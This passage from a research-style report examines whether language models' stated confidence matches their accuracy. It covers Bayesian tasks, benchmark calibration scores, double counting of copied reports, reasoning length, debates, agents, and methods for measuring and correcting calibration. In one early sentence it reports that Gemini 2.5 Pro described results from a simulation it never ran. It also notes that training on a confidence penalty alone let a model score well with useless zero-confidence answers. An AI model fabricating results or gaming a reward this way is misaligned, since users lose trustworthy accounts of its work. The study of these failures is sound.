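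Filbry and colleagues tested only the last condition, the computation, by supplying everything else. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave the models the prior, the probability of every measurement for each class, and the results of up to six experiments. Without written reasoning, no model calculated the posterior accurately. After a few experiments, the models' probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian that chose and analysed its own experiments. When the models could reason in writing first, they stated almost exact posteriors. In a harder version, where the likelihood has no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results from one it had never run. With a tool for running Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact answer.

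A model in that situation reports a real posterior, because the prior, likelihood and hypotheses are explicit and the calculation is nearly right. For ordinary questions, such as whether a drug interaction is dangerous or a legal citation is genuine, nobody supplies a likelihood, and longer calculation cannot make up for its absence. Even a correct internal probability helps the user only if the model writes down the same number. Statistical software outputs the posterior it computed, but a language model produces "80%" through a further prediction of text, which may not match its internal probability.

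The confidence reports may still be calibrated. A forecaster can be calibrated without using Bayes' rule, just as an experienced nurse might judge well which patients will recover. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that these reports are calibrated, so the only way to find out is to compare the stated probabilities with results.

### Measured calibration in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them write a probability for every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study uses the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a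 wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent expects to score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but it reflects both calibration and knowledge. A model that always gives a probability of 50 per cent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's 0.1875. A score above 0.1875 therefore does not prove miscalibration, but a score above 0.25 does, because a calibrated forecaster's expected score is never higher than that. Flash-Lite scored far above 0.25. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to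 25 per cent or above 80 per cent, and on spatial and word questions the answers it gave high probabilities were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, with an average confidence somewhat below its accuracy on all four kinds of question.

The same model does much worse on a harder set of questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions, and its leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and calibration error. To calculate the error, the testers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combine the gaps as a root mean square. The table shows some of the leaderboard's results as of late November 2026.

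| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

Newer models at the top of the list do better, but not consistently. The leader had an accuracy of 54.8 per cent and a root mean square error of 39 points. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 per cent, but errors of 20 and 51 points, so a much lower error evidently does not require much higher accuracy. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot exceed this error, so the model with the 20-point error had an average confidence of at most 67 per cent.

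Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly underconfident on one test and poorly calibrated on the other, and the way the exam's organisers chose the questions probably explains much of the difference. They accepted an exact-answer question for review only if several leading models got it wrong, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 answers and is right on 900, which is perfect calibration. If only the 100 questions it got wrong are kept, its confidence on them is 90 per cent and its accuracy is zero. Later models were not part of the filter, but they tend to get some of the same questions wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models look overconfident, and the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the exam, now maintains a version with continuing corrections.

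So the exam exaggerates how overconfident models are on typical questions. The error may still be harmful, because people who consult a model on hard problems are also selecting difficult questions. A model that recognised these questions as difficult could lower its stated confidence, as the one with the 20-point error seems to have done to some extent. Like a posterior, a model's confidence is calibrated or miscalibrated for a particular population of questions, so a single calibration figure is incomplete unless that population is specified.

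### Guessing is a different matter

Another widely quoted figure, the "hallucination rate" of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, looks like a measure of overconfidence but is not one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted),

or the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

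The formula does not use stated probabilities. Suppose two copies of one model have the same perfectly calibrated probability for every answer. One copy answers every question, and its rate is 100 per cent. The other answers only when its probability of being right is above 90 per cent, and its rate is much lower. The rates differ because the copies have different thresholds for answering.

That threshold can change a lot between versions of a model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that wrong answers fell from 92 per cent of failures for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. This helps users who prefer no answer to a wrong one, but a model could achieve the same reduction by declining more questions at random. To measure calibration on this test, Artificial Analysis would have to collect a probability with every answer, including a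 best guess for the questions that a model now declines.

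## Does an AI system's confidence outrun its accuracy as it gets more evidence?

For evolutionary trees, the amount of data is the length of the sequences. A language model can get more material to base an answer on in several ways: more examples in its prompt, more documents from a search, a longer chain of written reasoning, more answers to the same question, or more rounds of discussion. Examples and documents can give the model new information, while reasoning for longer or answering again only reprocesses what it already had. A document that copies another looks like new information but adds almost none.

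Going over the same evidence again can justify more confidence. Someone who checks a sum, for example, has no new data but is right more often. Overconfidence grows only if average confidence rises faster than accuracy.

The comparison has to use the same questions at every reasoning length, because models write more about hard questions. Suppose a model is always 85 per cent confident. It answers 90 per cent of easy questions correctly, using 500 tokens of reasoning, and 40 per cent of hard questions correctly, using 5,000. If we sort its answers by length, it seems to go from 5 points underconfident to 45 points overconfident, even if the extra reasoning didn't change its accuracy on either kind of question. The experiments below therefore vary reasoning length on a fixed set of questions.

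### Examples in the prompt

Examples are the closest counterpart to DNA positions, since each can add a little independent information. The coin experiments described earlier are only indirect evidence, because they compared the models' predictions for the next toss with an exact calculation, and the models did not report their confidence in a conclusion.

Examples can also change how a model processes a question. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, added three examples of slow, exploratory thinking to the prompts of ordinary models with about 32 billion parameters. They measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than the root mean square. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the error fell from 15.0 to 2.9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed (78.3 and 80.0 per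 cent). The examples came from other questions, so the model probably improved by imitating the way of thinking they showed.

### Documents that share a source

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) is the clearest test of whether models treat dependent evidence as independent. The researchers gave models 2,976 puzzles about a hidden fact that is true or false. Two sources each issue three reports on it, and each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source varies from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they always agree. The prompt includes all the numbers, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

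All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact posterior. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave the reports too much weight. The table shows the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the number that best fits Haiku's answers.

| Correlation within a source | Exact worth | Worth according to Haiku 5.5 |
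|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Suppose the fact is as likely to be true as false, the correlation is 1, and all six reports say "true". The six reports carry only as much evidence as two independent ones, so the posterior should be 78 per cent. With Haiku's weights it would be 97 per cent.

Haiku exaggerated even independent reports by a factor of 1.3, so not all of its excess comes from double counting. But the factor rose to 2.9 for fully dependent reports, which suggests that Haiku adjusted little for the dependence. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling Haiku to count only the earliest report from each source. Its mean squared distance from the exact posterior fell from 0.031 to 0.001 for fully dependent reports, but rose from 0.014 to 0.043 for independent reports, where the instruction discards good evidence.

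Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted the evidence, treating three fully dependent reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones respectively. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake, repeating the prior in 53 per cent of its answers. Because the prompt supplied the prior, the likelihood and the hypotheses, all these errors are failures of computation. Opus and Sol used a reasoning mode, while Haiku and Luna had theirs switched off, so the experiment can't show whether the better models did better because they were more capable or because they used reasoning mode.

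Real documents do not come with a stated correlation. In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus then treated three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 as worth 1.86 independent reports instead of 1.70, which is only mild double counting.

The number of reports was always six, so these results do not show directly what happens as reports accumulate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) varied the number in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claim in the reports was true. Each report had the same text but came from a different invented outlet. The table shows how often each model accepted the 80 false claims.

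| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims, their answers would be right about half the time, however many copies they were given. For the two small models, going from one report to three made acceptance far more common but no more reliable. Counting dependent evidence as independent produces this pattern, and the note tests whether that is the cause. The note did not change the small models' answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when the note was included.

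The small models, however, accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, which may explain part of the drop in its acceptance rate. Llama seemed to respond to the number of outlets rather than the number of reports, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

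These were True or False answers, which can change abruptly when the underlying probability changes only slightly, so Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure". The share of false claims that phi4 called true still rose from 33 per cent with one report to 96 per cent with three copies of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 11 per cent with one report to 59 per cent with three copies and 100 per cent with three differently worded reports.

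Copies are common. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, Metales and colleagues found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 per cent, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The invented copies carried no information, but a real reprint might carry a little if editors are less likely to reprint false stories.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with real web pages on 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions. Four models saw documents that contradicted their initial answer. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 per cent of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70 to 77 per cent. But when the answer changed, it took about two paraphrases on average and only about one and a half distinct documents. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment shows that repetition persuades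 models but not that it makes them miscalibrated.

There is also evidence that models underreact to repetition. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million trials with twelve models, in which a tool, document or user proposed an answer. Several messages in sequence moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. That is reasonable if the messages share a source, but too cautious if they are independent.

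Kawada and Kellis also found that models give too little weight to their initial odds. In arithmetic problems, nine models raised these odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65 before accounting for the message, whereas Bayes' rule uses a power of 1. With a power of 0.4, initial odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 2.4 to 1. If a model did this at every message, the effect of earlier evidence would shrink each time, which would limit how far the model's confidence could grow.

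Another kind of dependence remains dangerous, where a model's own inclination and a tool's report look like two pieces of evidence but can have the same flaw. For example, if a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the answer is 127), a model already inclined to make this mistake is more likely to accept it. Kawada and Kellis found that such shared errors reduce accuracy more than equally frequent random ones.

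### Longer reasoning

The experiments on reasoning length seem to contradict each other. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, concluded that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess the confidence labels (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given to 300 statements in United Nations climate reports, and they varied the limit on its reasoning. Accuracy was 41.7 per cent without reasoning, peaked at 45.0 per cent with a limit of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7 per cent at 768, and returned to 41.7 per cent at the maximum of 24,576. The guessed confidence levels were on average 6 per cent too high without reasoning and 21 per cent too high with 384 tokens.

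This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was predicting how confident the scientists were, not reporting confidence in its own answers. A model that predicts "very high" when the label is "high" has overestimated the scientists' confidence, but it might assign that prediction a low probability. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure also has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early gain could easily be due to chance.

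Lacombe and colleagues compare reasoning with web search. Searching raised accuracy from 45.0 to 88.3 per cent and reduced the excess confidence. New information may well be more useful than longer reasoning, but this comparison probably overstates the difference, because the climate reports print the label right after each statement, so a search that finds the report also finds the answer.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate their confidence in their own answers to five sets of questions, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning helped on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 per cent from low to high effort and the calibration error fell by 5.5 per cent. But on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, confidence outran accuracy, which rose only slightly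 while the calibration error rose by much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Average confidence on these rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. They interpret this as growing overconfidence, but confidence in wrong answers can rise even for a perfectly calibrated analyst. In the example of the coins with a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads, the exact posterior after ten tosses favours the wrong coin 17 per cent of the time (another 20 per cent of trials are ties), and its average confidence when wrong is 75 per cent. After a hundred tosses, it favours the wrong coin only 2 per cent of the time, but its average confidence when wrong is 82 per cent, because the few samples that still favour the wrong coin often favour it strongly. The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it includes the right answers too.

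Yoon and colleagues found instead that reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while their accuracy changed little. They tested models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, interrupting them at eleven points, from before any reasoning to the end of their normal reasoning, and asking each time for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration did not improve in models without training in extended reasoning.

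To find out why, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They removed the parts where it explored alternatives or backtracked, kept the parts that supported its final answer, and asked for its confidence again.

| Reasoning available | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
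| None | 69.7% | 15.0 points | 45.7% | 35.9 points |
| Only steps supporting the answer | 73.1% | 16.1 points | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| Complete | 72.7% | 4.2 points | 49.1% | 19.5 points |

The supporting steps improved accuracy slightly but did not improve calibration. Almost all the benefit came from considering other answers. This resembles the earlier problem of a comparison that leaves out a hypothesis, because a model that reads only the case for one answer has little to compare it with. The edit tests whether considering alternatives matters, but not whether the true answer was among them.

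The conflict between the results of Yoon and colleagues and those of Mei and colleagues might come from the range of reasoning lengths they tested. Yoon and colleagues started from no reasoning at all, whereas even Mei's lowest setting allowed some. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue past their normal stopping point by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve further. Perhaps models consider the main alternatives early in their reasoning and then mostly elaborate on the chosen answer. The type of question does not explain the conflict, since SimpleQA and both of Yoon's sets ask for facts. But the models differed, and SimpleQA is particularly hard, so only running both designs on the same models and questions would settle it.

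A missing true answer could also explain why more effort helped on GPQA but not on SimpleQA. GPQA is multiple choice, so the right answer is always among the options. On SimpleQA the model has to recall it, and if it can't, it only compares false answers as it reasons further, like the analyst who tests a fair coin by comparing only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. This is only an analogy, and the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. A direct test would give the model a list of options that includes the right answer for each SimpleQA question and check whether longer reasoning still increased the calibration error.

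### Predictable changes of mind

Under the martingale property, nobody can predict from a belief which way it will move next. Researchers can test whether reasoning has this property without knowing the right answers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the change in belief against the initial belief and uses the slope as a score. With a score of 0.1, beliefs that start at 0.3 and 0.7 end up an average of 0.04 further apart after one step of reasoning. The paper tests six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of real events, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers.

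The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for academic papers and 0.103 for opinions. Another model, usually GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed in the reasoning. Random errors in those ratings would tend to make the score negative, so they cannot explain the positive scores.

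A positive score does not by itself show growing overconfidence. If a model starts at 0.6 on questions where it is right 80 per cent of the time, moving to 0.8 is predictable but improves its calibration. There is some evidence that the movement usually made the forecasts less accurate. Set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, and at a score of around 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50 per cent. But this is a correlation across models and prompts, so the same weakness might cause both the predictable changes and the poor forecasts.

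### Asking again

Repeated samples show how a model's answers vary, but they add no facts about the world. Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. Ten answers to a question will all agree, but they will be right on only 70 per cent of questions. A user who treats the ten answers as independent would calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, that they are right. This is the same problem as the faulty balance, with a correlation of 1 between readings.

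Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. It is therefore plausible that repeated answers resemble dependent evidence, but this remains an analogy because correlated errors alone do not show how a model's stated confidence changes as it sees more samples.

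The effect of asking again also depends on how we measure confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversations, written confidence changed mostly with the number of turns rather than the evidence, mainly because of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The probability the models assigned to the token "True" when judging their own answers barely changed when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when someone proposed a different answer.

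### Debates

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must average 50 per cent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this to measure overconfidence without a judge. Ten models debated policy questions and privately stated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Each setting had 60 debates.

| Setting | After opening speech | After rebuttal | After final speech |
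|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In debates between different models, the excess of average confidence over 50 per cent grew from 23 points to 33, a clear case of confidence outrunning accuracy as a discussion goes on. At the end of 61.7 per cent of these debates, both sides claimed at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, but it could be reasonable in a single debate. Each side has just written a speech that the other hasn't seen, so both could have good private reasons for optimism. If both sides are calibrated, though, their average confidence over many debates must still be 50 per cent, whatever each of them knows.

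The last row of the table shows the effect of correcting the models' starting probability. Models told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent began with the right confidence, but it still rose by 7 points, compared with 11 without the information. The wrong starting point therefore explains much of the overconfidence, but not all of its growth. The remaining growth may arise because each debater states its confidence after reading its own latest speech but before reading the reply, and treats this one-sided sample of arguments as a fair one. Asking for confidence only after the opponent's reply would test this. The models may also have been playing a committed advocate, which would affect what they wrote in every round.

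Debating a question does not always entrench a model's view of it. When He and colleagues had two copies of a model debate forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was reliably different from zero. For decisions on academic papers, all 18 were positive. Repeated attempts at persuasion can also lower a model's confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that confidence declined step by step before models changed their answers. These are only cases in which the model gave in, so they don't show what happens to confidence on average.

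### Long tasks

An agent working on a long task gets new information from each search or tool call. *Last Step Matters* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of confidence with success during such work, using a stated confidence collected with every tool call. Average confidence was 77 per cent halfway through and 65 per cent by the end, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded. The agents were badly overconfident throughout, but the gap between confidence and success rate shrank from 46 points to 34 as they learned more.

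*DualStake* (2026) reports that a search agent performed about as well when it had to state its confidence after every retrieval as when it did not.

The gap falls as if evidence were gradually correcting a wrong starting probability, as in the analyses with wrong prior odds. This too is an analogy, because the comparison doesn't vary the agents' starting point. Prasad and Nguyen's method could test it by telling the agents before they begin that about 31 per cent of such runs succeed, then checking whether their confidence starts near that figure and stays there on average.

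## How can AI confidence reports be checked and corrected as evidence accumulates?

The experiments on copied reports, longer reasoning and debates used different models, questions and measures, so they can't show whether any one system's confidence exceeds its accuracy as evidence accumulates. To find out, a tester needs tasks with known answers, control over the amount of evidence, and enough cases to measure calibration separately at each amount.

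### A test at each amount of evidence

The test questions should come from a stated distribution, because a calibration result applies to a particular population of questions. A program could generate 10,000 claims, each true with probability one half, and reports on them that are each right 65 per cent of the time. The tester would show the system one report on every claim, then three, then ten, in separate chats, and ask each time how probable the claim is. The tester has to set the number of reports, because the system would probably choose to read more about difficult claims.

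Two variations would help explain any growth in overconfidence. The first adds copies of the same report, which the prompt identifies as copies. The exact posterior stays the same, so a rise in confidence with each copy suggests double counting. The second gives the system only one report but more time to reason, so any growth must come from the reasoning.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) varied the evidence in a more natural way, using HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, which included both, one or neither of the two it needed. They built this modified set mainly to train a model, but it would also suit a test with separate results for each of the three conditions.

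The number of cases depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a standard error of SE in a bin where a share p of the conclusions are true, the formula given earlier requires

n = p(1 − p) / SE².

For stated probabilities near 0.5, a standard error of 0.02 requires 625 cases (0.25/0.0004). Near 0.99, a standard error of 0.02 is too large to distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. Reducing it to 0.002 requires 2,475 cases (0.0099/0.000004). These counts apply to each bin at each amount of evidence. As in the tree simulations, more evidence leaves fewer cases in the middle bins. If one answer in 50 has a stated probability near 0.5, it takes 31,250 questions to get 625 such answers.

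A test needs fewer claims if they are invented, because the tester can calculate the exact posterior for each claim and compare the answer with it. The result then doesn't depend on which claims happen to be true. With real documents, the tester can't calculate an exact posterior and has to count right and wrong answers instead.

### Measuring the error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when N answers are in bins:

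ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. For stated confidences c_j and outcomes z_j (1 or 0), it is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c_j − z_j)².

Calibration error and the Brier score can disagree. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. A second model is also right 70 per cent of the time, but it states 90 per cent for half its answers and 50 per cent for the rest, and those figures match how often each half is right. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.17, because its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn that calibration error alone can mislead for this reason. They also report the probability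 that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is 0.5 for the first model and 0.74 for the second.

The measured calibration error is usually too high in small samples. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, ten in each of ten equally wide bins. In the bin around 45% confidence, the observed accuracy will typically differ from the true accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The average difference over all ten bins is about 10 points, so the model appears to have a calibration error of that size even though its true error is zero. The measured error falls to about 3 points with 1,000 answers and about 1 point with 10,000.

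This bias can create a false trend. Suppose more evidence moves all 100 answers into the bin around 0.95, and the model remains perfectly calibrated. Its apparent error still falls from 10 points to about 2.

Bins can also hide errors. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time whether its stated confidence is 91 or 99 per cent, a bin with equal numbers of each shows no error. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) therefore separates the bias due to binning from the bias due to limited data. Widening the bins increases the binning bias but reduces the bias due to limited data.

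*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. The method uses part of the data to learn at which confidence levels the model's confidence is too high or too low, then uses the rest to measure how far it errs in the predicted direction. Errors in the other direction count as negative, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. The paper also proves that no estimator can be completely unbiased. A tester could report this estimate next to the binned one, since in small samples the two usually err in opposite directions.

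A single average over all amounts of evidence can hide a trend towards overconfidence as evidence accumulates. Suppose a system states 80 per cent confidence in each of 500 answers based on one document and 500 based on ten. It is right on 450 of the first group and 350 of the second. The overall calibration error is zero because 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, but the system is underconfident by 10 points with one document and overconfident by 10 points with ten.

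*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that larger models had lower calibration errors, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size. The errors were lower because the larger models were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to a nearly fixed confidence. Giving a model more documents could lower its calibration error in the same way, so a tester should report confidence and accuracy as well as the error.

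Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, measure calibration separately at four limits on reasoning, but with only 47 questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73 per cent at the second limit to 65 per cent at the third, but each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. They asked each question three times, which does not make up for having so few questions. Their figures also seem inconsistent, because calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. They report a gap of more than 25 points at every limit, yet calibration errors of only 10.4, 5.0 and 1.5 points at the three limits that allowed reasoning.

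### Rescaling the stated probabilities

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T. With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The developer chooses T using questions with known answers, then applies it to new ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, fitted T on 1,000 factual questions and used a separate 1,000 for its experiments. Scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

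A fixed T, like a fixed power on the likelihood, works for every amount of evidence only if the system always exaggerates the log odds by the same factor. If the observations share an error, that factor grows with the number of observations. In the faulty balance example, where the correlation between readings is 0.1, the analyst exaggerates the log odds by a factor of 1 + 0.1(n − 1) after n readings. The table shows what happens if a developer fits T with ten readings, which gives T = 1.9, and uses it for every number of readings.

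| Readings | T needed | Average confidence with T = 1.9 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 68% | 68% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 93% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 99% | 74% |

The correction is perfect at the amount of evidence where the developer fitted it, slightly too strong with less and much too weak with more. Fitting T separately for each amount of evidence would fix this. It would also help with diagnosis, because double counting would produce a T that keeps rising with the number of documents.

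The best T for a language model can vary widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found a best T of 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A T of 0.97 leaves a stated probability of 0.95 almost unchanged, while a T of 8.94 reduces it to 0.58.

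*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) varied the amount of computation instead of the evidence, reading out predictions from language models after only some of their layers had run. The best T was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every reduced depth, and about 1 at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, T stayed near 1 at every depth. By analogy, training on varied amounts of evidence might produce confidence that needs no correction whatever the amount, but that would need to be tested.

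The correction may also need to raise confidence. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes a system that combines several pieces of evidence. In one test, the system was about 98 per cent accurate but underconfident, and raising T from 0.8 to 1.5 increased its calibration error from 13 to 31 points.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can instead train the model to state better probabilities. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected reward is

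p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual probability that it is right.

Both parts of the reward matter, the point for a right answer and the penalty for error in the stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the squared-error penalty, its accuracy fell to zero, because a useless answer with a confidence of zero gets a perfect score. The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with a point for right answers. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the point and the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer, while one trained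 with the point and the squared error was right 34 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version worked nearly as well as the squared one.

The next table gives calibration errors in percentage points from two studies. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on six other sets of questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of general questions.

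| Training | HotpotQA model, same task | HotpotQA model, other tasks | Mathematics model, same task | Mathematics model, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 40 | 34 | 47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 37 | 46 | 32 | 52 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 3 | 21 | 14 | 31 |
| The same, after preparatory training | – | – | 9 | 18 |

The reward clearly helps, with little or no loss of accuracy, but the benefit carries over only partly to other tasks. A model can also look well calibrated on one set of questions by coincidence. Damani and colleagues report that the model rewarded only for right answers stated 85 to 100 per cent confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90 per cent of the time.

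Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to how the model behaved before training. Three models they examined stated a confidence below 50 per cent in fewer than 5 per cent of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses a model produces, so it has few chances to reinforce low confidence. After training with the reward, the model was right 39.1 per cent less often on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

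Their preparatory training shows the model examples with confidence figures across the whole range. Each figure is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the result of the attempt shown (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of 50 attempts succeed, right answers get 0.8 and wrong answers get 0.3, so the average over all 50 attempts is still 0.6. On competition mathematics problems from 2026, this preparation lowered the calibration error at every limit on reasoning length they tried. At 10,000 tokens, the error fell from 23 points to 11.

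Finlay and colleagues ask a model for its confidence before and after reasoning, because it has different information at the two points. They train the first estimate to match the share of attempts that succeed, and the second to match whether the particular answer is right. On mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had less than half the calibration error of the best method that uses a single estimate. A developer could likewise ask for a confidence estimate after each document the model reads and score every estimate, so that the model gets feedback at all the amounts of evidence it will encounter.

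### Grouping sources and allowing for other answers

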